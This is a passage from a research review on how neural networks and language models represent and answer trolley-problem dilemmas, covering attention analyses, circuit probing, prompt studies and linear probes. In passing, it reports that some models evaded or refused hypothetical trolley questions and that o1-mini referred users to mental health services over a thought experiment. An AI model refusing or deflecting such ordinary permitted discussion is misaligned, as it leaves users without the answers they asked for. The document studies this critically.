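Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial scenarios to measure how each character affected their network's choices. They estimated how much a character's presence changed the probability of sparing its side, with the sizes of both groups held constant. A pregnant woman raised the probability by 0.12, a baby in a stroller by 0.11, a girl by 0.09 and a boy by 0.08. A criminal lowered it by 0.10, an old woman by 0.06, a cat by 0.05 and a homeless person by 0.04. Ordinary men and women had effects close to zero.

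The network's four highest-ranked characters are also the four that the website's visitors spared most often, in a slightly different order. The bottom of the ranking matches less well. Visitors spared cats least often, but a cat's estimated effect is only half as large as a criminal's. Averaging over artificial scenarios may hide an effect of cats that is large when humans face animals and small when the groups are mixed. These estimates only describe how the verdict changes with the input, and do not locate anything inside the network.

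### Where the biases seem to be

Goel and colleagues next looked for the layers and attention heads behind five biases, which concerned legality, gender, social role, age and species. For each head they computed

*I* = Var(*α*) · |Corr(*α*, *b*)|,

where *α* is the head's attention weights and *b* is the strength of the network's preference for the favored group. A head scores highly if its attention varies a lot between scenarios and the variation follows the bias.

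The bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer and the bias towards humans over animals mainly in the second, each with a score of 0.013. One head accounted for most of each score. The biases based on age and social role involved both layers. Goel and colleagues infer that the network identifies criminals early, from their tokens alone, but has to compare several characters to rank humans above animals.

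That inference is shaky because the measure is only a correlation with attention weights. A weight shows how much of a token's value vector the head passes on, but not what the vector contains or whether later steps use it. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, at least in recurrent networks, an older design. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews later experiments in which removing the most heavily attended tokens often made little difference. The input also gives no reason for the species bias to appear only in the second layer, since tokens identify cats and criminals alike from the start. A better test would be to switch off the suspected head and see whether the bias shrinks, as researchers have done with heads in large language models. Goel and colleagues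 propose restricting this head's attention to remove the bias, but they report no such experiment.

They also combined attention weights with gradients to explain single verdicts. In a choice between three men and three criminals, the criminal token received 27% of the relevance, and each of the two tokens for men received about 1%. The tokens for male and female doctors each received 3%, although the scenario contained no doctors. Absent characters do have tokens, but it is hard to see why a lack of doctors would be a better reason for the verdict than the presence of three men.

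### Circuit probing

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduced a method that includes a causal test. Researchers first guess a variable that the network might compute, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They then freeze the network's weights and train a mask, a set of on-off switches for the neurons in one block. The training favors masks that make the block's output similar for inputs that share a value of the variable and different for inputs that don't. It also penalizes every neuron left on, to keep the selection small.

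They then test whether the variable can be read from the selected neurons. They record the neurons' output for one random example of each value, then assign each new input the value of the example with the nearest output. To test whether the neurons are necessary, they invert the mask, which switches off the selected neurons and leaves the others on, and check how the network's answers change. As controls, they use random sets with the same number of neurons.

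In a toy network trained to compute *a*² − *b*² in arithmetic modulo 113, the two tests agreed. The neurons selected for *a*² identified its value with 99% accuracy, and removing them cut the network's accuracy from 100% to 0.8%. Searches for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, which the network could have multiplied to solve the task instead, selected no neurons.

Goel and colleagues applied the method to the 256 neurons in the second layer's feed-forward block, at the summary token. Their variable was a simplified version of the network's own scoring. They compared characters in pairs to work out a weight for each, with an ordinary man set to 1. They added up the weights on each side of a real scenario and labeled the scenario by the side with the higher total. If a baby weighed 2 and a criminal 0.5, one baby would outweigh two criminals.

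The mask selected 45 of the 256 neurons, and their output identified the higher-scoring side with 95.1% accuracy. Removing them reduced the full network's agreement with the score labels only from 92.1% to 90.8% of 350,000 test scenarios, a loss of 1.2 percentage points before rounding. A network that always chose left would agree with the labels in 77.7% of scenarios. The full network beats this baseline by 14.4 points, and removing the 45 neurons eliminates 8.3% of that margin. Removing random sets of the same size changed almost nothing, so the small effect is specific to these neurons.

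### Readable but mostly unnecessary

Goel and colleagues' result supports the claim that the neurons found by circuit probing encode the score and contribute a little to the verdict. This is weaker than their claim that circuit probing finds the neurons that "causally implement" the network's moral hierarchy.

The gap could arise because each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total. The attention heads may already have put the comparison between the two sides into the summary token's hidden state before the second feed-forward block acts on it. The 45 neurons take that state as input, so their activity would reflect the score even if they added nothing useful, and removing them would leave the comparison in place. Alternatively, the other 211 neurons may hold enough of the same information to compensate. Switching off the whole block would help to distinguish these explanations,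 because the verdicts should stay the same under the first but not under the second.

It is also unsurprising that the score is readable at this point, because the network computes its verdict from the summary token immediately after this block, and the verdict nearly always matches the score. However, the 8.3% figure may understate the neurons' effect, since it counts only verdicts that flip. If removing the neurons lowered a probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict would stay the same.

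Other studies have also found differences between what a probe can recover and what a network uses. Lepori and colleagues trained another toy network to compute *a*² + *b*, and a linear probe recovered *b*² from it with 100% accuracy. The task never requires *b*², but the probe could work it out from *b*. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens for the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

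### No need for a concept of a dilemma

Every input to this network is a forced choice between two groups. Since all of them are dilemmas, representing whether there is a dilemma would not help the network, and researchers have no contrasting examples for training a probe. The closest equivalent to the trolley problem in which the five people are already dead would be a scenario with nobody on one side, but the Moral Machine always puts at least one character on each side.

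The choices do vary in whether staying on course kills the larger group, as in the lever case, or the smaller one. The network could represent this difference because it receives the numbers and the intervention token. Goel and colleagues did not look for such a representation, and the network may not need one. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, a sum of character weights with fixed penalties for swerving and illegal crossing came within about one point of a neural network.

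The study is therefore evidence only about the verdict, and reaching one is unusually easy here because the network receives the type, number and side of every character as separate labels. A language model has to extract these from sentences before it can compare the two groups.

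## How language models answer trolley cases, and what they recognise

A language model's answers to trolley cases can show whether it has a stable verdict to look for and which details of a prompt that verdict depends on, although they can't reveal what happens inside the model.

### The classic cases put to OpenAI's models

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two OpenAI models about the lever and footbridge cases, 1,000 times each. Their lever prompt named the case without describing it: "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" In the rest of the prompt, they told the model to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who will die.

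In the lever case, 41.5% of GPT-4o's replies were yes and 30.7% were no, and most of the rest avoided a clear answer. The other model, o1-mini, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and 99.2% of its replies were yes. In the footbridge case, none of GPT-4o's replies were yes, compared with 40.1% of o1-mini's. Pfeffer and colleagues saw a "utilitarian turn" in these results and asked whether models that are better at logic are also more prone to utilitarian calculation.

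Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study using the same prompts on four models. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used two newer reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, alongside GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. He ran each case 1,000 times on each model. The share of replies in favor of pulling the lever was 30.3% for GPT-4o, 99.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 100% for o3-mini and 87.2% for o3. The shares in favor of pushing were 0.1%, 7.7%, 3.4% and 10.2%, in the same order. GPT-4o-mini is not a reasoning model, so a model can favor pulling the lever without being trained to reason.

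The lever prompt gives no numbers, yet typical replies from GPT-4o were "Yes, 1 person will die" and "No, 5 people will die". The model must have recalled these numbers from the standard case, prompted by the name alone. o1-mini recognised the problem less reliably. In 28 of its footbridge replies to Pfeffer and colleagues, it treated the question as a real crisis and referred the user to mental health services.

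### Naming a case and describing it

If the name of a case can prompt a model to recall its facts, it might also prompt a trained response. Himmelreich therefore tried several variants of each prompt, with 100 requests per model. One variant described the scene in full without naming the trolley problem. The table shows how many of the 100 replies were yes, no or neither.

| Model | Lever, named | Lever, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
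|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 17 / 69 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 12 / 86 | 71 / 29 / 0 |
| o3 | 86 / 0 / 14 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 43 / 27 / 30 |

GPT-4o mostly avoided answering when the prompt named the lever case and asked "Should I", but always said yes when the prompt kept "Should I" and described the case instead. It also said yes 99 times out of 100 when the prompt named the case but asked whether pulling the lever is "morally permissible". The evasions therefore seem to come from the combination of the name and "Should I", since GPT-4o nearly always answered prompts that contained only one of them.

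Himmelreich concludes that all four models converge on pulling the lever once the prompt no longer triggers refusals. But when one of his own variants named the case and asked "Should you pull the lever?", 59 of GPT-4o's 97 clear answers were no.

In the footbridge case, the description had its largest effect on the reasoning models. They refused less often, and the share of yes among their clear answers rose from 14% to 71% for o3-mini and from 11% to 61% for o3. The 14% figure is based on only 14 replies.

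One explanation is that the name triggers a trained default of refusing or answering no, while a description makes the model weigh the case afresh. But the description also states that the body will stop the trolley and save the five, which the name leaves open. Doubt about whether pushing would work is a common reason not to push. The default would also have to depend on the question, because when the prompt kept the name but asked whether pushing is permissible, o3-mini answered yes 53 times and o3 only 9.

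A "yes" from GPT-4o-mini can be a poor guide to its verdict. The model answered yes all 100 times when the prompt named the lever case and asked whether to pull the lever. Himmelreich then asked whether the user should *not* pull it, and spelled out the two possible answers. The model chose "Yes, don't pull the lever" 91 times. Huang measured this kind of bias in other models, but here it favours "yes".

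GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. It said yes to the original lever prompt in 30% of its replies on March 5, 2026 and in 14% nine days later, though OpenAI's servers reported the same version of the model. The rate barely changed within the first session, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Himmelreich suspects changes to the safety filters or other software around the model. If he is right, some refusals may not be reflected in the network's hidden states. That is a good reason to run such experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on fixed software.

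### The loop case separates the models

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five newer models, with their reasoning switched off (or nearly off) and then on. Each scenario got three replies per setting. The trolley cases included the loop, in which the death is a means of saving the five but nobody pushes the victim. With reasoning off, the majority verdicts on whether the act is permissible were:

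| Model | Lever | Loop | Footbridge | A rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | No | Don't use a death as a means |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 | Yes | Yes | No | Don't use physical force |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Save the most lives |

Four of the five models gave the conventional answers to the lever and footbridge cases but split evenly on the loop case. A researcher who tested only the first two cases would treat these four models as alike and might look for the same variable in all of them. With three replies per case, the patterns are only suggestive, and other rules would also fit them. Outsiders could study the internal basis of only the pattern shown by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5, because those models have open weights.

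The reasons these two models gave don't match their verdicts. Both rejected pushing because it treats the stranger merely as a means, a principle that seems to forbid the loop case as well. Madur asked for the verdict before the reasons, so the principle may be a standard justification that the models added afterwards.

Some of the replies also show that a model can recognize a case from a description that doesn't name it. On the footbridge prompt, Claude compared the act with diverting the threat in the standard trolley problem. On the lever prompt, GPT-5.5 contrasted the victim with those in other trolley variants. The scenarios as Madur prints them mention no such variants. Madur warns that texts about the classic cases are almost certainly in every model's training data, and that the models' agreement on the lever may partly reflect a memorized consensus. Himmelreich's described prompts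 have the same weakness, because a model can still recognize the puzzle without its name.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

In a larger study, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons models give before a verdict with those they give afterwards. They wrote 640 short dilemmas modeled on the Moral Machine, so none is a footbridge case. The models reasoned step by step before choosing in one condition, and chose first and then explained their choice in the other.

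Samway and colleagues used another language model to sort the stated reasons into 16 types. The sorting model scored 0.82 out of 1 against human labels. Half the types, such as saving the most lives, were consequentialist, meaning that they appeal to outcomes, as utilitarianism does. The rest were deontological, such as protecting the vulnerable or treating everyone equally. For each condition, the researchers subtracted the deontological share of reasons from the consequentialist share. They also scored how often the models favored the larger group when the groups differed in size, from 0 for never to 1 for always.

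| Order | Consequentialist minus deontological share | Favoring the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then verdict | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Verdict, then reasons | 0.23 | 0.64 |

In Samway and colleagues' results, models' reasoning before a verdict is on average split almost evenly between deontological and consequentialist, with a slight consequentialist lean, although the paper says it tends to be deontological. The difference between reasoning before and after a verdict is clearer. When models explained a choice they had already made, they appealed to outcomes more often, even though they had saved the larger group less often.

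When a model gives its verdict before its reasons, the reasons can't have caused the verdict. The model has computed its choice by the time it writes the first word of the verdict, and everything it writes afterwards can draw on that word. The last token of the prompt is then usually the place to search, and the explanation is weak evidence about what the hidden state there contains.

When a model gives its reasons first, its verdict may form later. The score for favoring the larger group was 0.15 higher in this condition, so in some scenarios the models chose differently than they would have if they had answered at once. In those scenarios, a researcher looking for the verdict would also have to search the tokens of the written reasoning. The result doesn't show that most verdicts form this late, because a model may often reach the choice it would have made anyway.

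Samway and colleagues also found that the reasons models gave before choosing correlated more strongly with their choices than the reasons they gave afterwards. They take this as a sign that prior reasoning is more faithful, but note that they can't establish causation. Across models, those that mentioned the number of lives more often also saved larger groups more often, which doesn't show that the reason produced the choice in any particular dilemma. Researchers could test that by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from the edited text.

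In Madur's study, turning reasoning on changed few verdicts. The majority verdict flipped in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The ethical theory that a model named as the basis for its verdict changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Claude's stability is not very informative, because it wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, but Qwen averaged 2,639 and still kept its verdict in about nine out of ten scenarios. So for most of these scenarios, the hidden states before any written reasoning are a sensible place to start looking for the verdict.

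Training changed the verdicts more than switching reasoning on did. In Samway and colleagues' dilemmas, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.58 for favoring the larger group, and a version with further training in reasoning scored 0.87. A direction found in one version may therefore play a different role in the other.

### Other languages and 52 models

Two large tests from 2025 use the same kind of self-driving-car dilemma. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated 460 scenarios into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models. They wrote the start of each answer, up to the words "it should save", so that the model's next words had to be its choice. This reduces refusals and puts the verdict at a fixed position in the text, which is convenient for examining the hidden states.

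Most models' preferences varied with the language. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, choices favored animals more often in a group of languages that includes Georgian and Filipino than in the others. Machine translation may explain some of this variation. If it doesn't, these models don't compute their choices purely from a representation of the dilemma shared across languages. Rewording a dilemma also changed some choices. In a smaller test of two Llama 3 models in 14 languages, at least four out of five paraphrases led to the same choice in 75.9% of cases.

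bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models on between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios each. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to human preferences, but newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones. Many models had the same preferences as people in a more extreme form. Saving the larger group raised the probability of a choice by more than 0.9 in the GPT-4 models, compared with about 0.6 in people.

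Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, and it matters here because its weights are public and it is small enough to study in detail. Its preference for the larger group was −0.3, meaning it tended to save fewer people. Yet in several of the 31 trolley replies coded in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, the instruction-tuned version of the model favored diverting the trolley to save more people. A preference measured in one format therefore may not carry over to another. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study, the model was asked to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", and *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that very small changes to such labels can alter conclusions about a model's moral preferences.

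### Five dead people on the track

Altered puzzles show more directly whether a model responds to the case in the prompt or to the famous case it resembles. *Misguided Attention*, by the GitHub user cpldcpu (2024), collects such puzzles. Its "No Trolley Problem" is a lever case in which the five people are already dead. By November 2024, only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had solved it.

cpldcpu compares the failures to the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which people apply a practiced routine to a problem that only looks familiar. The entry doesn't say how many times each model tried, so it is better read as an anecdote than as a failure rate.

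Doctors reported similar errors in their own field. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) changed a detail in lateral thinking puzzles and medical ethics dilemmas, then ran each question ten times on seven models. The models often gave the "expected" answer rather than one that fitted the case, they write in a passage quoted by the news site Mind Matters (2025). The researchers offer the examples as illustrations of the problem, not as an estimate of how common it is.

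Some of these failures are limited to older models. In 2024, cpldcpu already noted steady improvement, especially with OpenAI's o1 models, which could correct early mistakes by reasoning before they answered. The best comparison for 2026 models is the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues. The models it tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, still failed on about half of the altered riddles, and in 90.8% of those errors they looked for a trick that was no longer there.

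Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other models, getting 91% of the real and altered riddles right overall and losing the least accuracy on the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues say that no model used extended reasoning, but Madur left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of his comparison because Google's interface always makes it reason at least a little. Its lead may therefore come from reasoning, and the average failure rate may be a poor guide to how models of its generation perform with reasoning switched on.

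### A stored answer, careless reading or an ambiguous prompt

Suppose a model answers "pull the lever" when the five people are already dead. It may have recognised the trolley problem and given the usual answer, as the recall hypothesis predicts. It may have missed the word "dead", as it might miss one odd detail in any long sentence. Or it may have interpreted the prompt in a way its author didn't intend.

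Fascendini and colleagues have the best evidence for stored answers. They gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which they could hardly do unless they had memorized them. The more fully a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). Careless reading would also cause errors on altered riddles, but it would not obviously cause more of them on riddles the model had memorized.

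*ReverseMath (2026)*, a study of altered mathematics problems, describes a model that worked out the correct new answer, −1. The model then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem. Careless reading doesn't explain this error, because the model had already used the changed details correctly. Such reversions were more common on older sets of problems, which are more likely to be in the training data.

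Ambiguity can produce similar errors. Some replies to the lever prompt in Himmelreich's study were "Yes, 5 will die." These may reflect the prompt's wording rather than a failure to understand the case, because the prompt doesn't specify whether to count deaths after pulling the lever or after waiting. Fascendini and colleagues found that a few of their altered riddles could still have a clever answer, and changed their main scoring to accept it. Their results held under both scoring rules. The trolley prompt is less ambiguous, but a model might still read "five dead people" as a mistake for five people who are about to die, because otherwise there would be no dilemma.

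The usual answer doesn't prove that a model overlooked the change, because a model can take a new detail into account and still reach the same verdict. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* gave several models a case in which five people had deliberately tied themselves to the track, while the one person on the other track had tripped by accident. Grok 4.20 gave the usual answer, to pull the lever, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to do nothing. Both mentioned how the people had come to be on the tracks, but each model's response is a single answer.

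Better prompts can separate some of these explanations. Researchers could remove the ambiguity by stating in the prompt that the five died yesterday and that nobody can save them. They could also ask the model to restate the facts before it answers, though this would draw attention to the odd detail and might prevent the failure. They could also compare the dead-people prompt with its floodwater version, because equal failure on both would suggest careless reading rather than a stored answer.

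Without changing the prompt, researchers could check whether the fact that the five are already dead can still be read from the model's hidden states at the last token, just before it answers. If it can't, the model probably lost the detail while processing the prompt. If it can and the model still says "pull", the detail didn't determine the verdict, and a stored answer becomes the more likely explanation.

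## Reading a dilemma from hidden states with linear probes

Researchers can check whether a hidden state still holds a detail such as "the five are already dead" by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one direction in latent space along which two kinds of prompt differ. Three studies from 2026 trained probes on moral scenarios, and one concludes that a language model represents the tension in a dilemma without having settled on a judgment. How much such a result shows depends largely on how the researchers labeled the hidden states and what they compared the dilemmas with.

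### How to build a probe

Researchers first run the model on a set of prompts and save the hidden states at one layer. They need one vector per prompt, so they take either the last token's hidden state, which is the better choice for a verdict, or the average over all the tokens.

Next, they label each vector, for example 1 for a dilemma and 0 for anything else, and fit a classifier. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns a hidden state **h** into a probability

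*p* = σ(**w**·**h** + *b*),

where σ is the same function that turned the Moral Machine network's score into a probability.

Training adjusts the weights **w** and the offset *b* until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The trained **w** is the probe's direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical recipe, which rescales every coordinate to mean zero and variance one and penalizes large weights. The penalty makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

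An alternative is to take the difference of means, which requires no training. If **μ**⁺ is the average hidden state of the dilemmas and **μ**⁻ is the average of the other prompts, the direction is

**θ** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻,

and a new hidden state's score is **θ**·**h**. This works best when each dilemma has a matched partner without one, because whatever the two texts share cancels out in the subtraction.

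Finally, researchers test the probe on prompts that it did not see in training. They have to keep related examples together, in either the training set or the test set. For example, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, each question supplied many similar hidden states from one written chain of reasoning, so the researchers divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. Only 17% of the hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B were positive examples, so a probe that labeled every example negative would have been 83% accurate. Instead of accuracy, the researchers reported the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 50% for random guessing.

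### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. A dilemma adds (2, 0) to it, and words about trolleys add (2, 2). Four prompts then give these hidden states:

| Prompt | Dilemma? | Hidden state | Difference-of-means score | Logistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | No | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Tram timetable | No | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.05 |
| Floodwater | Yes | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.95 |
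| Lever | Yes | (4, 2) | 8 | 0.95 |

The dilemmas average (3, 1) and the other prompts average (1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly what a dilemma adds. It classifies prompts badly, though, because the timetable and the floodwater prompt both score 4.

Logistic regression can separate all four prompts, for example with **w** = (3, −3) and *b* = −3. The floodwater prompt gives 3×2 − 3×0 − 3 = 3, a probability of σ(3) ≈ 0.95. The timetable prompt gives 3×2 − 3×2 − 3 = −3, a probability of about 0.05. The negative second weight cancels the effect of the trolley words.

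If the hidden states in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the ideal logistic weights are Σ⁻¹(**μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻), as *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) notes. Logistic regression then corrects the difference of means for how the hidden states vary within each class.

That correction helps with classification but can make the direction worse for other purposes. The logistic direction (1, −1) equals one dilemma step, (2, 0), minus half a trolley step, (1, 1). Adding it to a hidden state to make the prompt more like a dilemma would also make the prompt less about trolleys. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this weakness in a study of true and false statements. Its difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as its logistic ones, and the difference-of-means directions influenced the models' outputs more.

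Neither method can make up for badly chosen prompts. If the researchers train only on the recipe and the lever prompt, both methods find the direction (4, 2), which mixes dilemmas with trolleys. The halfway score is 10, so the probe wrongly labels the timetable, which scores 12, a dilemma and the floodwater prompt, which scores 8, a non-dilemma, even though it classifies both training prompts correctly.

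### The "moral direction" in earlier models

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) found a moral direction in BERT, an early transformer that encodes text as vectors. They gave it questions such as "Should I lie?" and applied principal component analysis to the resulting vectors. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, without using labels. The direction accounted for 25.64% of the variance, and positions along it correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4, so the score did not depend on the verb alone. But the score for "eating meat" was far off, at −0.6 compared with 0.8 from the people online. The result also depended on choosing clearly good,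 neutral and bad verbs, since random sets of verbs gave a moderate correlation at best.

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues tried the method in five languages and found further limits. With simple averages of the token vectors from one multilingual model, the correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.30 to 0.10. They rose to between 0.74 and 0.86 after the researchers trained the model to produce better vectors for whole sentences. Even then, the models relied heavily on individual words and had trouble with negation, which would be a serious problem for telling "pull the lever" from "do not pull the lever". In an earlier paper, *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), "have fun" got a better moral score than "be moral".

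Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, used principal component analysis on pairs of everyday scenarios, such as a toothbrush with soft bristles and one that hurts the gums. Using a single direction in an OpenAI embedding model, they identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time. But a scale from bad to good, or from painful to pleasant, is little help with a trolley case, in which both options are bad.

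### Six moral foundations and 300 dilemmas

A dilemma might instead involve several directions, one for each moral consideration. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this idea in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* using moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that people's moral judgments draw on a few innate concerns, called foundations. The study uses six, each paired with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and liberty and oppression. Hämmerl and colleagues cite critics of the theory who reject its claim that the foundations are innate and call its choice of them "contrived".

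The main experiments used OLMo-2 1B, a small open base model with 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson had 40 pairs of sentences, mostly written by the chatbot Claude. One sentence in each pair had moral content, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. He averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in each sentence, trained a logistic probe on 32 of the pairs and tested it on the other eight.

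Each of the six probes reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer and at least 93% in the first layer. The model has done little to combine words into a meaning by that point, so individual words may be enough to tell these sentences apart.

The directions of the six probes were distinct but related. Their average cosine in a middle layer was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, that Reblitz-Richardson probed in the same way. The foundations therefore have something in common that these other concepts lack. It could be morality, or moral sentences could simply be more emotional, which he did not test. He found no sign of the theory's division between foundations that protect individuals and those that bind groups together, but his test could not have reached the usual level of significance because there are only ten ways to split six foundations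 into two groups of three.

He then turned to dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. The six foundations make 15 pairs, and each pair had 20 scenarios, for 300 in all. In one care-versus-authority scenario, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Each scenario again had a neutral counterpart, and he trained a separate probe for each pair of foundations to distinguish the dilemmas from the neutral texts.

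If a dilemma is made up of its two foundations, its direction should lie close to the plane that contains theirs. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the share

*S* = ‖proj(**w**)‖² = (**w**·**u**₁)² + (**w**·**u**₂)²,

where **w** is the dilemma probe's direction, scaled to length 1, proj(**w**) is its projection onto the plane, and **u**₁ and **u**₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the plane. The share is 1 if the dilemma direction lies in the plane and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. In three dimensions, if the plane is a flat floor and **w** is (0.3, 0.2, 0.93), then *S* is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, and the direction points mostly upwards.

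For comparison, he calculated the share for mismatched pairs, meaning planes formed by two foundations that were not in the dilemma.

| Model and measure | Own foundations | Mismatched foundations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B, highest layer for each pair | 0.118 | 0.044 |
| OLMo-2 1B, average over all layers | 0.091 | 0.039 |
| OLMo-2 7B, highest layer for each pair | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, highest layer for each pair | 0.118 | 0.045 |

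The main figure, 0.118, is biased upwards because it uses the highest value across 16 layers for each pair of foundations, which favors chance fluctuations. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and gives the average over layers as the unbiased comparison. The gap there is 0.052, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.037 to 0.069, which excludes zero. A random direction would have a share of about 0.001.

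A share of 0.118 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees between the dilemma direction and the plane of its own foundations, and 0.044 corresponds to about 78 degrees from a mismatched plane. The dilemma directions therefore lean towards the right foundations, but only slightly. Dilemmas with a foundation in common also had more similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for those with none in common.

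### Does the model represent the tension itself?

Reblitz-Richardson's abstract ends with a much stronger conclusion: "The model represents moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment." He bases this on how evenly the dilemma directions drew on their two foundations. The average was 0.486, where 0.5 is a perfect balance. He reasons that if the model already represented a judgment in favor of care over authority, its dilemma direction should lean towards care.

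However, the study did not decode a verdict. Its labels were "dilemma" and "neutral", and the models did not have to choose between the foundations. In the nurse example, the nurse has already given the painkiller, so there is no choice left to make. To show that a judgment is absent, researchers would have to look for one, for example by asking the model whether the nurse acted rightly and training a probe on its answers.

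One would also expect an even balance from a model that had chosen an answer. Each direction summarizes 16 training scenarios. If a model favored care in eight of them and authority in the other eight, the leanings would roughly cancel out. A verdict might also lie along a direction outside the plane, such as one for "this act was right", and the balance between the two foundations could not show it.

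Contrasting the dilemma with neutral text causes another problem, because a probe that detected only the topics of care and authority would also produce a balanced direction. A scenario about a nurse, a patient's pain and a hospital protocol mentions both topics whether or not they conflict. A better comparison would be a story in which the nurse follows protocol and the approved painkiller immediately relieves the patient's pain. That story has both foundations but no tension between them, so a probe that could tell it from the dilemma would be better evidence that the model represents conflict.

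Much of the case for "tension" also rests on the roughly 88% of the dilemma direction that lies outside the plane. In his discussion, Reblitz-Richardson attributes this remainder to features of conflict, such as a sense of trade-off, but in his results he says it probably reflects a difference in style, because the foundation sentences are plain statements while the dilemmas are little stories. Style does seem to matter, since the dilemmas clustered apart from the foundations when he compared the full directions, and this separation disappeared once he kept only the part of each direction within the space of the six foundations.

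Some of the remainder must also be noise, because each dilemma probe had 2,049 parameters but only 32 training texts. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on random resamples of the data, he counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with the original was above 0.7. Since 0.7² is 0.49, a direction could pass even if resampling moved half of its squared length elsewhere. So even if a dilemma's true direction lay entirely in the plane, its measured share could be well below 1.

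The dilemma probes' accuracy can't settle the matter, because each probe was tested on only four pairs. The probes averaged 94.2% in their best layers. Reblitz-Richardson describes the test set as about four examples, although scores such as 87.5%, or seven out of eight, suggest that he counted the eight texts separately. Even a perfect score on eight independent texts would be compatible with a true accuracy of 63%, and choosing the best of 16 layers makes a high score by chance more likely. He therefore treats these scores only as a sign that the dilemmas are easy to tell from neutral text.

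The foundation probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance at classifying the dilemma stories. Yet the moral text still scored higher than its neutral partner along the probe directions in more than 90% of pairs. The stories had shifted all the scores, so the old cutoff no longer worked. A trolley probe that fails on a new kind of prompt may therefore have a usable direction but a bad threshold.

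The lever case also fits poorly into this design. Each of the 15 pairs sets two different foundations against each other, but the main consideration on both sides of the lever case is harm to people, which falls under care. The study supports a modest claim about dilemmas in general, that their representations overlap a little with those of the concerns they involve. It does not establish whether these models represent the conflict in a trolley case, or a verdict on it.

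### Probes for five ethical frameworks

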